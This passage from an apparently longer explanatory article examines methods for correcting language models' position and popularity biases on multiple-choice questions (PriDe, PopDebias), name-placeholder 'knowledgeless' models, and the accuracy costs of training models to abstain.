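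corrected probability of option i = (pᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (pⱼ / πⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i, πᵢ is the prior for its letter, and the sum runs over all the options.

In the example, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1 when A is Lee and 9 to 1 when A is Park. Each candidate has the letter A once, so their effects cancel in the geometric mean of the odds, √(4 × 9) = 6. The prior is therefore 6 to 1, or about 86% for A and 14% for B. With Lee as A, the correction gives

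Lee: 0.80 / 0.857 ≈ 0.93
Park: 0.20 / 0.143 = 1.40

After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, Lee has 40% and Park 60%.

PriDe estimates the prior from a small share of the questions and uses the average for the rest. Rotating the options on 5% of four-option questions adds only 15% to the computation. In tests of 20 models, PriDe corrected more answers than it made wrong, and most of the answers it changed were low-confidence ones. A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

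The method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them for GPT-3.5 from 100 answers per question. The method may also be less necessary for chatbots. It corrects the probabilities of the first piece of text in an answer, such as the letter A, but *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the full written answers of instruction-tuned models depended less on the order of the options.

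### Correcting for fame

PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues proposed along with PopMCQ, starts from the same formula but uses a prior that rises with an option's popularity. In practice, it replaces the division by πᵢ with multiplication by a weight:

wᵢ = 1 − b × popularityᵢ / highest popularity among the options

The strength b depends on how famous the options are and how confident the model is. In the paper's own example, b is 0.73 and C is the right answer:

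| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model's probability | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Corrected probability | 22% | 27% | 30% | 21% |

A further step moves all the probabilities closer to 25% but doesn't change their order. The correction changes the model's choice from A to C without using any new information about the question. If A had been the right answer, the same correction would have made the model wrong.

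PopDebias raised average accuracy from 44% to 76% in PopMCQ's popular trap. But the right answer in that setting is always the least famous option, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. Falcon 7B rose from 26.5%, about chance level, to 76.2%. It is hard to believe that the model already contained the knowledge needed for that many correct answers.

The results for the reverse version, where the right answer is supposed to be the most famous, are also weak evidence that PopDebias does no harm when fame is a good guide. Abdallah and colleagues draw that conclusion because accuracy rose by 2.5 points. But the weights can only make the most famous option less likely relative to the others, so they can't correct a wrong answer when the right answer is the most famous. The gain must come from questions where the researchers had too few obscure options and used the baseline options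 instead. PopDebias may well have lowered accuracy on the other questions.

A tester needs to know which cue a model is relying on before correcting for it. PriDe corrects for a model's preference for certain option letters, not for famous answers. As expected, it changed the accuracy of four models on the popular trap by only −1.5 to +0.9 points.

### Why removing a good cue lowers accuracy

When the options are in random order, position carries no information about the right answer, so removing its influence does not reduce accuracy on average. Fame can be informative, with a cue validity of 63% for city populations in the data of Lehmann and colleagues.

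If a model knows the answer for half of the pairs of cities and uses fame for the rest, its expected accuracy is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 82%

If the model ignored fame and guessed instead, its accuracy would fall to 75%. An overly strong correction could lower accuracy further, because it would also change some of the answers the model knew.

For a question about city sizes, there is little reason to give up the accuracy a cue provides. In hiring, an employer may have to accept a less accurate choice because a cue such as the applicant's name shouldn't count. The simplest way to reduce reliance on such cues is to remove names from the applications before the model reads them, although schools, hobbies and earlier jobs can still suggest a person's gender or ethnicity.

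### Supplying the missing evidence

Giving a model the relevant facts can make it less reliant on cues without this loss of accuracy. For example, the models Hu and colleagues tested made very few errors once they had profiles of the scientists. A search tool can often find such material automatically. But it may find nothing about a village school board candidate, or return information about someone else with the same name, and models tend to repeat errors in the documents they are given.

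Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models that store hardly any facts about particular people and places. They replaced the names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for a name throughout a document. The models could still learn grammar and how to reason from a text, but not where Dante was born. Software makes the same replacements in users' questions and documents, then puts the real names back into the answer.

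For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models of the same size on the same text with the names left in. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on each test. These are the results, in per cent, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Test | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| LAMA, relevant text supplied | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| Natural Questions, with search | 35.7 | 44.9 |
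| TriviaQA, with search | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, with search | 79.6 | 84.2 |

LAMA is the test of facts that Petroni and colleagues built, Natural Questions contains questions from real users, and FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true. The knowledgeless model could recall almost nothing, but it made better use of documents than the ordinary model. It also abstained more often (19% versus 11% on Natural Questions). When it could decide whether to search, it searched for 56% of those questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model.

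The paper describes the relative gains with search as 20–25%. That is about right for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the gain on FEVER is only 6%. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions. We don't know whether a large model would benefit in the same way.

Placeholders should also stop a model from guessing a person's nationality from the form of a name, or choosing a city because it is famous. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy and abstention, not reliance on such cues, so this is only a plausible side effect. The placeholders don't hide everything, since pronouns still reveal gender and the software missed about 10–13% of the names in the training text. Placeholders also can't stop a model from preferring the first option. The user loses all the useful answers an ordinary model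 can give without a document, whether from recall or from a good cue.

### The price of abstaining more

If no evidence is available, a model can abstain, and developers can encourage this through scoring or training. Cohen and colleagues used LAMA to compare two ways of getting a model to abstain. In the first, the model abstained whenever its confidence was below a threshold. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on part of the training questions, tested it on the rest, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and fine-tuned it again.

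The study reports precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) and recall. If recall is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, the averages for five models of each kind work out roughly as follows, per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, threshold | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Ordinary, trained to abstain | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| Knowledgeless, threshold | 28 | 19 | 53 |
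| Knowledgeless, trained to abstain | 23 | 8 | 69 |

For the ordinary models, training prevented 17 wrong answers but also five right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times (5/17) as much harm as a right answer does good. This is clearly the case for medical advice, but in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does no harm, the user would do better with the threshold.

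This kind of training, like deducting points for errors, does little to discourage answers based on a good cue, because it relabels only wrong answers. Developers could discourage correct cue-based answers too by relabeling any answer that the model also gives for invented people with similar names. But the model would then learn to abstain on Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, which it may well know.
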